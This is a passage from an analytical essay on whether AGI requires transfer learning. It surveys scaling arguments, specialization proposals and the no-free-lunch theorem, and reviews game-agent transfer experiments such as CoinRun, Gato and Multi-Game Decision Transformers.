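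*Is Generality Just a Bag of Capabilities?* observes that advocates of general systems tend to assume this calculation favors such systems. The paper tentatively suggests that the evidence so far may favor specialized models, because the leading general ones cost so much to train and run. That worry is reasonable for a company with a dozen tasks to automate, but it matters much less for AGI, where the number of tasks is enormous.

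The saving per task, C − c, is also a measure of transfer. Adaptation takes less training than starting from scratch because the model has already learned part of what the task requires. If broad training instead interferes with the new task (negative transfer), c can exceed C, and then no number of tasks can make up for S. The calculation therefore favors broad training only if transfer works.

A developer could get around this by spending S on a system that builds specialists automatically. By automating the engineers' work, the system could reduce the cost of each specialist from $1 million to $100,000. The arithmetic would be the same, but nothing learned from one task would help with the next. This is the best case for coverage without transfer, since automation might make starting from scratch cheap enough to do thousands of times.

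### Tasks that nobody listed

One objection, related to the argument about fixed skills in a changing world, is that the list of tasks is never complete. *LLMs won't lead to AGI*, a forum discussion of an interview with François Chollet, attributes a version of this objection to him. If an assistant receives 1,000 requests a day and its specialists cover 99 percent of them, ten requests a day are still not covered. If all ten differ, new specialists for them would cost $1 million a day even at the reduced price.

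Drexler's backstops are the natural reply, and they may be enough for many new tasks. When a government introduces a new tax form, a builder has weeks to produce a specialist and plenty of instructions to work from. But a driver who hears an ambulance behind her has only a few seconds to respond, which is too little time to build one. Some tasks also have too few examples to train a specialist from scratch.

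The system must also detect when a task is new. Drexler suggests representing tasks and services as points in one mathematical space and choosing the service nearest to the request. A request to clean an antique wedding dress would lie close to laundry, and the laundry service might ruin the dress before the system detected that the task was new.

*Is Generality Just a Bag of Capabilities?* replies that coping with unforeseen situations requires adaptability, which is not the same as generality. It points out that bacteria are the most adaptable organisms known but far from the most general. But bacteria adapt over generations, as badly suited ones die and better suited ones multiply. This works because the population survives many individual failures, but a surgical robot can't be allowed to fail that often.

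Coverage is therefore most convincing when the list of tasks is known in advance, changes slowly and comes with plenty of data. Otherwise, it needs either a very fast builder or some transfer.

### Transfer as a by-product of scale

Proponents of scaling agree that transfer matters but argue that it doesn't need a separate breakthrough. Gwern made this argument in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), after OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 only to predict the next piece of internet text. Yet the model could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, an ability nobody had designed into it and its much smaller predecessor, GPT-2, had barely shown. Gwern concluded that networks generalize better when developers make the model, the data and the computing power large enough.

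Part of the explanation is that training on varied tasks favors shared features. When one network trains on many tasks, they all adjust the same weights, so a feature that helps with thousands of tasks gets more reinforcement than one that helps with a single task. For example, recipes, chemistry lessons and crime novels all become easier to predict if the network somehow represents that things in a freezer get cold. The network can then use that feature on kinds of text it was not trained on.

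Gwern describes the process as a competition between memorizing and understanding. In his example, a network can either memorize sums or learn a procedure for adding, which he estimates takes up as much space as tens of thousands of memorized sums. Suppose the figure is 50,000. Numbers below 100 form only 10,000 ordered pairs, so a network trained on nothing larger does better to memorize. Numbers below 1,000 form a million pairs, and the procedure takes a twentieth of the space needed to memorize them all. Training therefore favors shortcuts unless the data are large and varied enough to favor methods that also work on new cases.

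Training a model to predict text keeps pushing it to improve after the easy gains have run out. A predictor that knows nothing about text needs 8 bits per character. Learning how often each letter occurs reduces this to about 5, and learning vocabulary and punctuation reduces it to 3 or 4. At around 2 bits, the sentences begin to make sense, while people manage about 0.7. Later improvements can be very small. By Gwern's estimate, always choosing correctly between "he" and "she" saves less than 0.02 bits per character. However, fixing the errors that remain increasingly requires knowledge of the world or reasoning. One such error is forgetting that a character has died.

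The other part of the explanation is that training over many tasks rewards learning how to learn. Internet text contains countless short passages that each follow their own pattern, such as a list of English words with French translations or a column of countries and capitals. Many of these patterns are too rare for the network to learn separately, but it can reduce its error on all of them by learning a general routine that works out the pattern from the first few lines and applies it to the next. After training, the routine may still work when a user supplies a pattern the network has never seen, an ability called in-context learning.

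Researchers at DeepMind saw the same effect in reinforcement learning. Matthew Botvinick, whom Gwern quotes, said the effect simply happens when a system with a memory trains on a series of related tasks and reward shapes how it uses that memory. "You can't stop it," he said. His group saw the effect with every network design they used.

Whether skills transfer seems to depend on how varied the training is. In CoinRun and Procgen, test games with computer-generated levels, agents that trained on hundreds of levels learned those levels individually and got worse at others. Agents that trained on thousands began to cope with levels they had never seen. Atari games vary much less from one play to the next, which may be why agents learn so little from them that is useful elsewhere. However, the CoinRun and Procgen results only show transfer between levels of the same game, which is about the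 closest kind of transfer there is. They don't show that training on CoinRun would help with a very different game, such as chess.

Gwern also had doubts. He found it logically sound that a perfect predictor of text would have to understand the world, but the argument reminded him of a magic trick. Training might need more text than exists, or the network might keep learning surface facts and never anything deeper. GPT-3 persuaded him that these obstacles were not fatal. *Is Generality Just a Bag of Capabilities?* raises a doubt that GPT-3 resolves less easily, which is that scaling might produce breadth without much transfer. A model that has practiced 10,000 tasks looks the same as one that transfers well until someone tests it on a task unlike any of them. That ambiguity is one reason proponents and critics of scaling drew opposite lessons from DeepMind's Gato.

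Transfer also depends on more than the size of the network. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) lists conditions that must hold before extra size helps at all. The network must stay numerically stable and pass a useful learning signal to most of its weights. The method that adjusts the weights must keep making progress, which many older methods fail to do, and the hardware and software must support training at that scale. Under the by-product view, progress on these general problems brings transfer with it, but money alone is not enough to reach AGI.

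Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and an early believer in scale, no longer expects scaling to be the main source of progress. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he called 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and expected another age of research from 2026, give or take a few years. His view counts against the idea that scale is enough, but it leaves open whether the new research would have to be about transfer.

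### Generality as the wrong target

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun, 2026) argues that human intelligence is not general. It claims that even Magnus Carlsen, probably the greatest chess player in history, is bad at chess, because ordinary computers beat him easily and he is good only compared with other humans. According to the paper, people seem general to themselves because they don't notice the tasks they cannot do. It concludes that AGI is a confused goal.

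Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk had already objected in December 2025 that this line of argument rests on a confusion between general and universal intelligence. They said the brain is general in the sense that it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have limited amounts of all three and can therefore handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. That seems true, but it hardly affects whether AGI needs transfer, because AGI is usually defined as having roughly the human range of abilities, whether or not that range deserves the word "general".

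The paper proposes replacing AGI with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, a system "capable of adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do" and of adapting to useful tasks beyond human reach. The measure of progress is how fast the system learns new skills. This is close to Chollet's view of intelligence, except that it drops people as the standard of comparison.

Goldfeder and colleagues expect specialized systems to outperform general ones. They argue that a system that must fold both proteins and laundry will probably fold proteins less well than one that only folds proteins, unless it develops specialized parts inside. They also argue that if a system spreads a finite amount of energy over an infinite number of tasks, each task gets practically none. This second argument assumes that effort spent on one task does nothing for the others, whereas in the cost example the shared cost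 S benefits every task at once. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks helps when the tasks have a common structure, but warn that it does harm when they compete for the network's capacity.

The methods the paper recommends still involve transfer. It argues that to adapt quickly, a system should first acquire generic knowledge through self-supervised learning, in which it predicts parts of unlabeled data from other parts. It also recommends a world model, an internal simulation that lets the system plan, partly for zero-shot transfer. The paper therefore rejects general intelligence as a goal but favors much the same ability as those who consider transfer essential to general intelligence.

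### The no-free-lunch theorem

Goldfeder and colleagues also use the no-free-lunch theorem to support specialization. According to this theorem, no learning method is better than any other when averaged over all possible problems. Suppose a forager learns that one of four mushrooms is edible and another is poisonous, and must guess about the other two. Both may be edible, only the third, only the fourth, or neither. If these four cases are equally likely and she guesses that both are edible, she gets two, one, one or zero right, an average of one. Any other guess has the same average. David Wolpert proved the general result in 1996, showing that every learner averages 50 percent on unseen examples over all problems with two possible answers.

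Blake Richards, a neuroscientist and AI researcher at McGill University, used the theorem in a podcast interview to argue that nothing can be good at literally everything. He granted that the theorem covers all possible tasks, most of which nobody cares about, and that people show human-level generality is possible. He therefore relies on intuition when he predicts that no single system will fold proteins, manage traffic and chat about a grandmother's visit. He thinks a system must eventually "place its bets" on some kinds of task.

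People and machines do learn, so the problems they face cannot be a random sample of all possible problems. If the theorem applied to these problems, it would rule out far more than AGI. Every labeling of the mushrooms would be equally likely, so the first two would provide no information about the others, and the forager could not learn anything. Transfer would fail too, because one task would contain no information about the next.

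In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) made this reply precise. The Kolmogorov complexity of some data is the length of the shortest program that produces it, so data with a pattern have low complexity. Almost all possible data have no such pattern. At most one in 2⁹⁹ (about 6 × 10²⁹) of all 1,000-bit strings can be produced by a program at least 100 bits shorter than the string. Real datasets, by contrast, compress easily. Neural networks also favor simple patterns, even in fields they weren't designed for. The researchers rearranged tables of data, on subjects such as airline delays, into images and trained vision networks on them. The networks learned much better than chance, although the images had no spatial structure. Even language models with random weights gave higher probability to simple sequences.

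These results show that the theorem fails as an argument against general learners, but they give less support to transfer. The preference for simple patterns that carried over from photographs to airline delays came from the network's design, not from anything a network had learned from photographs. A single learning method that works in many fields resembles DQN, which learned each of its 49 games separately. Transfer requires two tasks to share something more specific, such as walls, opponents or traffic laws.

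*Response to Blake Richards* argues that the "general" in AGI should be read as in "in general, Boston has nice weather", which allows for exceptions. An AI as general as a capable person would not need to know how to fold proteins, because it could download AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-structure program, or study the field and invent something similar. The essay suggests that if the mathematician John von Neumann had 30 years, a laboratory and all the relevant literature, he might well build a protein folder, a robot that directs traffic, or a chemical factory. Although folding proteins and directing traffic have almost nothing in common, much of the work of figuring out what to build and then building it is similar across projects.

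This reply allows specialists to do all the final tasks, much as Drexler proposed. But if von Neumann is better at his second project because of his first, he is transferring skill between fields that look nothing alike, which is the hardest kind of transfer. The essay's argument therefore still requires transfer, but by whoever builds the specialists rather than by the specialists themselves.

### How much of the necessity claim survives

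Of the three positions, only coverage is an outright denial that transfer is necessary. The argument holds only if the question is what AGI requires in practice, and only for tasks that aren't urgent and have enough data. It fails if AGI is defined to include transfer.

The by-product view contradicts the idea that researchers must achieve transfer as a separate stage before AGI. If the view is right, transfer will improve along with other abilities, and people who wait for a separate breakthrough before taking AGI seriously may wait for something that never happens. Transfer could still be necessary for AGI under this view, and even a good sign of how close AGI is.

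Goldfeder and colleagues reject artificial general intelligence as a goal, so their position does not directly conflict with a claim about how to reach it. Their own goal requires fast learning, and they recommend transfer as a way to achieve it.

The by-product view is therefore the main alternative to the view that transfer needs a separate step, and it can be tested with the quantities in the cost example. If broad training is enough, c should be well below C even for a task unlike anything in the training data.

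## The view that failure between two games proves little either way

No single pair of games could settle whether broad training is enough. An agent trained on Pong may fail or succeed at Pac-Man for trivial reasons that have little to do with how close AGI is. This view is about evidence, so someone who holds it can still believe that AGI requires transfer.

This view relies on a distinction from cognitive science between competence, what a system is able to do, and performance, what it does on a particular occasion. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, gives the example of infants, who drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity. Yet in a puppet show, they stare longer at an object that floats in the air than at one resting on a surface. They seem to expect things to fall, and may drop toys only because they can't control their hands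 well. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the distinction also applies to AI, so passing or failing one test doesn't prove whether a system has an ability.

### Unequal players and dissimilar games

The person in the Pong and Pac-Man example brings a lifetime of experience, and unequal preparation can produce a gap in performance even between systems of similar ability. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes a case in which people beat language models at matching verbs to subjects in sentences with nested clauses. The people had received instructions, practice and feedback, but the models had received none. Another researcher, Lampinen, then put a few examples in the models' prompts, and they did as well as people or better. Equalizing preparation would be much harder in Pac-Man, because a short briefing can't supply a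 lifetime of experience.

The human side of the comparison needs checking too. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns of "anthropofabulation", the habit of judging other minds against an inflated idea of human ability. Researchers have tested what people bring to a new game, but those who use the popular example just assume that a human Pong player would do well at the second game.

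The two games also have less in common than they seem to a person, who sees two games about moving something around a screen to score points. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) note in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* that color is irrelevant in Pong but distinguishes ghosts the player can eat from ghosts that kill in Ms. Pac-Man. The controls differ as well, and a Pong player should meet the object coming toward it, while a Ms. Pac-Man player should usually avoid an approaching ghost.

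### What Pong rewards

Delfosse and colleagues also found that Pong agents may not learn to follow the ball at all. The enemy paddle follows the ball with a short delay, so their positions are almost perfectly correlated, and an agent can do very well by watching the paddle. When the researchers made the enemy paddle invisible but let it keep playing, the agents' scores fell to about the level of random play. The agents' reliance on the enemy paddle probably also explains why they missed the ball when Delfosse and Blüml made that paddle stop moving.

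The agents' original scores did not reveal the shortcut, and maps of the parts of the screen that influenced their choices even highlighted the ball. The researchers found the shortcut with a different kind of agent, which works from a list of objects and their positions. When they removed the enemy paddle from its list, the agent learned to play both the normal game and the one with the invisible opponent. It could learn to follow the ball, but ordinary Pong had not required it to.

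Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, offered a more general explanation in 2022. He thinks a network learns features that are useful elsewhere when its training data vary so much, and in such entangled ways, that no simpler rule gives the right answers. If a simpler rule does work on the training data, the network may learn that instead, and the rule may fail as soon as the situation changes.

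Suppose every dog in a network's training photographs is standing on grass. The network may be able to recognize dogs just by looking for green at the bottom of the picture. If the photographs also show dogs on sofas, in snow and half hidden behind fences, that rule fails, and the network has to find something that dogs have in common. Shah expects real-world data to have this kind of variety much more often than computer-generated data. He thinks this is why networks trained on photographs often help with new tasks, while training on Atari games can hinder the learning of other Atari games. He makes an exception for new tasks that could have come from the same generator as the training data.

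### The CoinRun study

Shah cited *Understanding RL vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), a study of CoinRun, a game in which the agent runs and jumps past enemies, lava and buzzsaws to reach a coin at the end of the level. The levels are computer-generated and differ only in layout. The rules stay the same, and the objects come from a small set of drawings.

The researchers trained a network on new levels for about 2 billion steps, until it failed only about one level in 200. They then calculated how much each feature in a middle layer raised or lowered the network's estimate of its chance of success. Some features responded to coins, some to buzzsaws and others to enemies. To check this, they edited the weights to remove the buzzsaw feature. The agent then lost 12.76 percent of levels to buzzsaws, up from 0.37 percent, while its losses to enemies hardly changed.

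Objects were what the random layouts rearranged, and the researchers found clear features only at that level. They proposed that interpretable features tend to arise where the training data vary enough, and called this the diversity hypothesis. To test it, they trained two networks on each of seven fixed sets of levels, ranging from 100 levels to 100,000. Two researchers then judged whether eight features in each network consistently picked out the same kind of object and affected the estimate in a sensible way. The averages were as follows:

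| Training levels | Unseen levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

Every network completed more than 99 percent of the levels it had trained on, so the differences appeared only on unseen levels. The networks trained on 100 levels seemed to have memorized how long each level lasted, and their features responded to irrelevant objects in the background. An agent trained on ordinary Pong, which hardly varies, probably resembles these networks more than those trained on 100,000 levels.

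Hilton and colleagues called their hypothesis "highly unproven". Judging the features was subjective, the judges could partly guess how many levels a network had trained on, and they stopped judging once the trend seemed clear. Even the best networks probably recognized objects by small patterns of pixels, which would be useless in a game with different drawings. When the researchers generated the drawings at random as well, they still could not get clear pictures of what the network was detecting, perhaps because simple visual shortcuts were still enough to win. If so, variety helps only when it makes shortcuts fail, which fits Shah's explanation.

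How well an agent handles unseen levels also depends on its network and training method, not only on the variety of levels it trains on. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, which introduced CoinRun, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) found that agents with DQN's type of network still did noticeably worse on unseen levels than on training levels after training on 16,000 levels. Agents with a deeper network, taken from a DeepMind system called IMPALA, did better on unseen levels at every size of training set. Covering random patches of the screen during training also helped, as did sometimes replacing the agent's chosen action with a random one. A limit of one training method may therefore disappear with another, even in the same game.

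### Why success can mislead too

Suppose that training on Pong halves the practice an agent needs for Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. The agent may have learned something about bouncing balls, or it may only have kept its edge detectors. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) noted in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* that many networks trained on photographs develop similar first-layer features, which respond to edges and patches of color. These features seem to be useful for many tasks, so they could help the agent with Breakout even if nothing it learned about paddles or balls carried over.

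Earlier training sometimes helps even when its labels are meaningless. Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020), in *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, trained networks on photographs with random labels, so one picture of a cat might be labeled a truck and the next a violin. They could still learn a new task faster than networks that started from scratch. *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (2020) describes an experiment in which researchers cut the new task's images into blocks and shuffled them, which destroyed most of the recognizable objects. Earlier training still sped up learning. The researchers concluded that reusing features matters a great deal, especially when the tasks look similar, but that some of the benefit comes from simple statistics of the pixels.

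*Pre-training with Synthetic Data Helps Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) revisited an earlier finding that training a network on Wikipedia first made it better at controlling simulated walking robots, an apparent case of far transfer from language to movement. It added a comparison with meaningless sequences of symbols, in which a random table set the chances of each symbol following another. Over 12 sets of robot data, the average score was 67.7 with no earlier training, 69.9 with Wikipedia and 73.6 with the meaningless symbols. Both kinds of training produced positive transfer, but knowledge of language can't explain a gain that meaningless symbols produce at least as well.

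An agent may also succeed because the new game closely resembles one it has trained on. Table tennis is a poor test of far transfer for an agent that has trained on 50 games, including tennis. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell makes a similar point in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, where she says that a language model can sometimes piece together an answer from similar questions in its training data. She also recalls Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oscar Pfungst showed that the horse failed whenever the questioner didn't know the answer, because it had been reading people's faces to see when to stop.

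### How far one result should move the odds

Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate how much a result should change someone's mind. Let "near" mean that AGI will arrive within ten years and "far" mean that it won't. After an agent fails,

new odds of far against near = old odds × P(failure if far) / P(failure if near)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone starts with even odds that AGI is near and thinks an agent trained on one game is 95 percent likely to fail at another whether AGI is near or far. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.95 = 1, so the odds stay even after the agent fails. This seems about right for a DQN-style agent trained only on Pong, which would almost certainly fail at Pac-Man even if another laboratory were a year away from building AGI by a different method.

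Now suppose failure is 95 percent likely if AGI is far but only 50 percent likely if it is near. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.50 = 1.9, so a failure lowers the probability that AGI is near from 50 percent to about 34 percent. That change is noticeable but far from proof.

With the same numbers, success would shift the odds much more than failure. Success would be 50 percent likely if AGI is near and 5 percent likely if it is far, so it would multiply the odds that AGI is near by 10 and raise the probability from 50 percent to 91 percent. But the 5 percent assumes that agents rarely succeed for trivial reasons. If edge detectors or a familiar-looking game make success 40 percent likely even when AGI is far, success multiplies the odds that AGI is near by only 0.50/0.40 = 1.25. Failure also becomes less informative, because it multiplies the odds that AGI is far by only 0.60/0.50 = 1.2.

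The strength of a failure as evidence therefore depends largely on how likely the tested system would be to fail even if AGI were near. A small network that has seen only one game would very likely fail. The most capable general system of its day should be considerably less likely to fail, so its failure at an unfamiliar game would be better evidence that AGI is not near.

### When failures add up

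The best reply is that the evidence can come from more than one pair of games. If agents keep failing across many games, with many methods and over many years, trivial explanations become harder to believe. If ten agents fail independently, and each failure has a ratio of 1.9, together they multiply the odds of "far" by 1.9¹⁰, or about 613. However, if all ten fail for the same reason, such as having trained on a single unchanging game, the ten failures are worth little more than one, and the combined ratio stays close to 1.9. Testing different methods and games is valuable because it makes a shared cause less likely, which repeating the same experiment every year does not do.

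Firestone gives an example of a failure that persisted under a fairer test. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers don't learn to speak, but they may just have the wrong vocal tract. So researchers raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, with a human family and taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar. With the vocal tract ruled out, it became more reasonable to conclude that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language.

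Excuses for failure also need evidence. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) cautions that without it, people can invent a new excuse whenever a result contradicts their theory. Someone could blame the controls after one failed experiment, the colors after another and the training method after a third, and never stop believing that the agent has a hidden ability.

The wider results of Delfosse and Blüml count against some of the excuses for failure. They tested agents built with methods published between 2015 and 2025 on about 30 altered versions of 17 Atari games. Many of the changes made the games easier. In one, for example, a chicken had to cross a highway where the cars stood still. Every type of agent still scored lower overall on the altered games. The researchers also gave people 10 to 15 minutes of practice on one of 15 games, then tested them on the original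 and an altered version. People did better on the altered version in 13 of the 15 games, usually by a lot. They did worse in Ms. Pac-Man, where the researchers had changed the maze, but the agents' scores dropped further.

These failures are stronger evidence than a failure between Pong and Pac-Man. Differences between games can't explain them, because the controls and scoring stayed largely the same. The weakness of any one method can't explain them either, although some methods did better than others. IMPALA's average on the altered games stayed above that of human experts, even though it lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15 games in the comparison with people. But all the agents had trained on games that hardly varied, while the people had a lifetime of other experience, so the failures may well share a cause.

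Shah's explanation also has some of the independent support it needs. In CoinRun, training on more varied levels raised the share of unseen levels that agents completed from 63 percent to 99 percent. Nim, by contrast, still failed when conditions became fairer. The CoinRun result covers only near transfer, though, so researchers have to measure transfer between different games to find out whether variety helps there too.

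### What a diagnostic test needs

A test that could tell a real lack of transfer from these other causes of failure, and real transfer from a lucky success, would need at least the following:

- *Many unseen tasks.* They should range from close relatives of the training tasks to very different ones, so that one lucky or unlucky pair can't decide the result. Atari games lack ready-made variations for this purpose, according to *HackAtari* (2024), which introduced 50 of them for 16 games. The collection has since grown to more than 224. Delfosse and Blüml warn that agents may become overfitted to the published variations, so testers should keep some secret.
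- *A from-scratch baseline.* This is the usual comparison with an agent that trains only on the new task. The robot experiment suggests adding another agent that first trains on meaningless data. Only an advantage over both agents would suggest that the content of the earlier training mattered.
- *Matched experience.* Each agent should get the same amount of practice on the new task and the same instructions. A benchmark based on the game *Sonic*, which Cobbe and colleagues took as a model, let agents train as long as they liked on some levels but gave them only a million steps on the test levels. Full matching is possible only between machines.
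- *Varied surface features.* Testers should change colors, drawings and controls while keeping the underlying game the same. An agent that relies on a particular arrangement of pixels will then lose its advantage.

Changing a task's surface features can make the task harder. Mitchell and a colleague gave language models letter puzzles with a scrambled alphabet, and the models did much worse than on the normal version, while people did about equally well on both. According to Millière and Rathkopf, other researchers replied that the scrambled version required counting, which language models did badly without extra tools. With games, testers can check for this problem by training an agent from scratch on the altered version. If it learns that version as quickly as another agent learns the original, the change probably hasn't made the game harder.

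## Transfer experiments with game-playing agents

Since 2016, researchers have run many experiments like the fair Pong and Pac-Man comparison, in which two agents differ only in whether they learned another game first. Most change part of that design. Some allow no practice on the new game, some train the agent on dozens of games beforehand, and some compare the experienced agent with a different kind of agent that hasn't learned another game. These changes can determine whether an experiment seems to show transfer.

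### Experiments from before the large models

In 2016 a DeepMind team led by Andrei Rusu built *progressive networks* to keep old skills and reuse them. They trained a network on one game and then froze its weights. For the next game they added a new network beside the old one, with connections that let the new network use whatever the old one computed. The team trained on Pong, River Raid and Seaquest, then on 12 other Atari games picked at random. Compared with learning from scratch, the earlier training helped in 8 of the 12 games and hurt in two. When the team instead copied the old weights and let all of them change, only 5 of the 12 games benefited. *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) reports that Rusu's team found transfer difficult because Atari games differ so much in visuals, controls and strategy.

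Other researchers built agents that represented games as objects instead of pixels. In 2017 Ken Kansky and colleagues introduced schema networks, which learned rules of cause and effect in Breakout, such as what happens when a ball meets a paddle, and used them to plan. The networks kept playing well without further practice after the researchers raised the paddle or put a wall in the middle of the screen. A standard deep learning agent did much worse after the same changes. DORA, a model of human relational learning by Leonidas Doumas and colleagues, learned Breakout, where the paddle slides left and right. It then played Pong well immediately by treating "above" and "below" as it had treated "left" and "right".

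DORA's success shows that a machine can carry a skill from one arcade game to another. But both systems received a scene already divided into objects, which a network such as DQN has to work out from pixels. Transfer is much easier once a program describes both games as a ball and a paddle.

OpenAI's 2018 *Sonic* benchmark, *Gotta Learn Fast*, had 47 practice levels and 11 test levels, and agents could take up to a million steps on each test level. Reaching the end of a level earned at least 9,000 points. PPO, an algorithm that adjusts the probability of each action directly, averaged about 1,500 points from scratch and about 3,100 after training on the practice levels. The same pretraining raised the average for Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, only from about 2,700 to about 3,000. People who had practiced for two hours averaged about 7,400.

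According to the published results, Dharmaraja, the team that won the contest built on this benchmark, used a modified version of PPO with pretraining on the practice levels. This contradicts John Carmack's statement that the winners learned from scratch. Keen Technologies' *Research Directions*, the slides for Carmack's talk, makes the more modest claim that a million steps is plenty to learn without any transfer. Rainbow's score from scratch fits that claim reasonably well. The contest tested transfer between levels with the same hero, controls and physics, so it is weak evidence about transfer from Pong to Pac-Man.

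### Gato and its four held-out tasks

By 2022 the leading approach was to train one network on as many tasks as possible. Reed and colleagues built Gato, a network with 1.2 billion weights that learned 604 tasks together, including Atari games, robot control, image captioning and chat. Most of its control data were recordings of specialist agents, whose actions Gato learned to predict. It reached at least half the specialist's score on more than 450 of the tasks, an achievement in multi-task learning.

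To test transfer, the researchers withheld four tasks. They trained a smaller version of Gato, with 364 million weights, on everything else, and then *fine-tuned* it, meaning that they continued its training on a limited number of demonstrations of one withheld task. They did the same with a version that had seen only tasks from the same family, a version that had seen only text and images, and a network with random weights. The results, relative to the network that started from scratch, were as follows:

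| Withheld task | Trained on everything | Same family only | Text and images only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole on a cart | Best | Second best | No benefit |
| Assembling parts with a simulated robot arm | Best, by a small margin | Second best | Harmful |
| Collecting apples in a 3D world | No better than same family only | Close to the maximum score | Some benefit |
| Boxing (Atari) | Worse than scratch | Worse than scratch | Worse than scratch |

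Boxing is the only one of the four tasks that resembles the Pong and Pac-Man example. Reed and colleagues suggest that transfer failed because Boxing's screens look very different from the other data. That is a little surprising, since Gato's data included dozens of other Atari games, and training on those games alone did not help either. Rohin Shah thinks Atari games vary too little to force a network to learn useful features, which would explain both results.

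Gato did much better at a robot task similar to one in its training. Its training data included a robot stacking red blocks on blue ones, and the researchers fine-tuned it on 500 human demonstrations of stacking blue on green. Gato succeeded in 60 percent of attempts, compared with 0.5 percent for a network trained from scratch on the new task. Gato's fine-tuning also included some simulated demonstrations, which may have widened the gap, but a gap this large is hard to dismiss. But in early tests without fine-tuning, putting part of a demonstration of a new task in Gato's prompt did not significantly improve its performance. Its working memory could hold only a few moments of a game.

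The paper started a dispute on LessWrong about whether these results showed failed transfer or an early stage of scaling. One critic compared Gato to a cloud drive holding all the specialist agents, plus a script for choosing among them. On this view, the researchers had shown that one network can store hundreds of skills, but not that learning one skill helps with learning another, and anyone who needed a new skill could fine-tune the most similar specialist instead of using Gato.

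Oliver Sourbut similarly read the held-out results in *Gato's Generalisation* as showing that fine-tuning is fast after closely related training, slow without it, and worse after distracting training. He also suspected that some of the benefit came from *burn-in*, meaning that almost any training, even if it teaches nothing relevant, may move random weights somewhere from which learning is easier. An extra baseline trained on meaningless data is useful for checking this.

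Gato's defenders compared it with earlier attempts to train one network on several Atari games, which had suffered badly from interference between the games. Only a few years before, a single network had needed special techniques to reach even mediocre play. Gato used ordinary training on far more varied tasks, and interference no longer stopped it from learning them. They reasoned that if greater scale had reduced the harm, still greater scale might produce a benefit. One defender said he would have been surprised to see much positive transfer from such a small model and so few tasks. Defenders also pointed out that the cloud drive is not always available, because the demonstrations may come from people or from programs that are too slow to use.

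Critics asked whether Gato had shown transfer between dissimilar tasks, and it mostly had not. Its defenders were partly answering a different question, whether a larger successor would, and the four held-out tasks could not settle that. Their best evidence was that larger versions of Gato adapted to a robot task from fewer demonstrations, but that was transfer between stacking tasks. Keen Technologies cites Gato as a case where learning a game from scratch beats fine-tuning. This is accurate for Boxing, the only game tested.

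### Learning an unseen game after 41 others

In *Multi-Game Decision Transformers* (2022), Lee, Nachum and colleagues trained a single network on 41 Atari games and withheld five: Alien, Ms. Pac-Man, Pong, Space Invaders and Star Gunner. The training data were 4.1 billion steps of play recorded while DQN agents were learning, so they included both poor and expert play. The network learned to predict the future score as well as the next action. During play, it picked a high but plausible score and then an action likely to lead to it, which let it play better than the average play in its training data.

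The researchers then fine-tuned the network on 1 percent of the recorded play from each withheld game. They also tried several other pretraining methods, and every pretrained agent beat one trained from scratch on the same data. The multi-game transformer did best, and its results on new games improved with size.

The cleanest evidence comes from conservative Q-learning (CQL), one of the algorithms compared with the transformer. Lee and colleagues tested CQL with and without pretraining on the 41 games, and the pretrained version did better, which is positive transfer under a matched comparison. The transformer's larger advantage is harder to interpret because the agent trained from scratch used CQL, so some of the gap may come from the transformer's design. The researchers also had the resources for only one training run of each model.

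The agents also differed from a person playing Pac-Man for the first time because they all learned the new game from recordings of another agent's play, so they never had to discover that eating dots earns points. An agent that had to explore for itself might benefit less from its earlier games, or more if they had taught it how to explore, but the experiment didn't test this.

Later work has reduced the new data needed much further. *MHWA* (2026) describes a model that learns to predict both the game and good actions. After pretraining, it was fine-tuned separately on Gravitar, Ms. Pac-Man, Pong, Robotank and Yars' Revenge, using only 5,000 steps of expert play per game, less than six minutes at normal speed. It was competitive with an earlier model, JOWA, on Pong and Yars' Revenge, fairly close on Ms. Pac-Man and Gravitar, and weaker on Robotank.

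In Gravitar, random play scores 173 and DQN scores 473. *MHWA* averaged 310.5 over three runs, about 46 percent of the way from the random score to DQN's. The larger version of JOWA got 33 percent of the way and the smaller one 71 percent, which suggests that extra size does not reliably help in a single game. These results are impressive for a few minutes of play, but the comparison is among pretrained models, so it doesn't show how much the earlier games contributed.

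### Positive, negligible and negative transfer in three games

Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026) came much closer to the simple experiment in *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*. They trained agents on Breakout, Space Invaders or Pong for 10 million steps, replaced the output layer because the games have different controls, and then trained the agents on one of the other two games. For comparison, they trained agents of the same design on only the new game. They ran each experiment three times with different random starting points.

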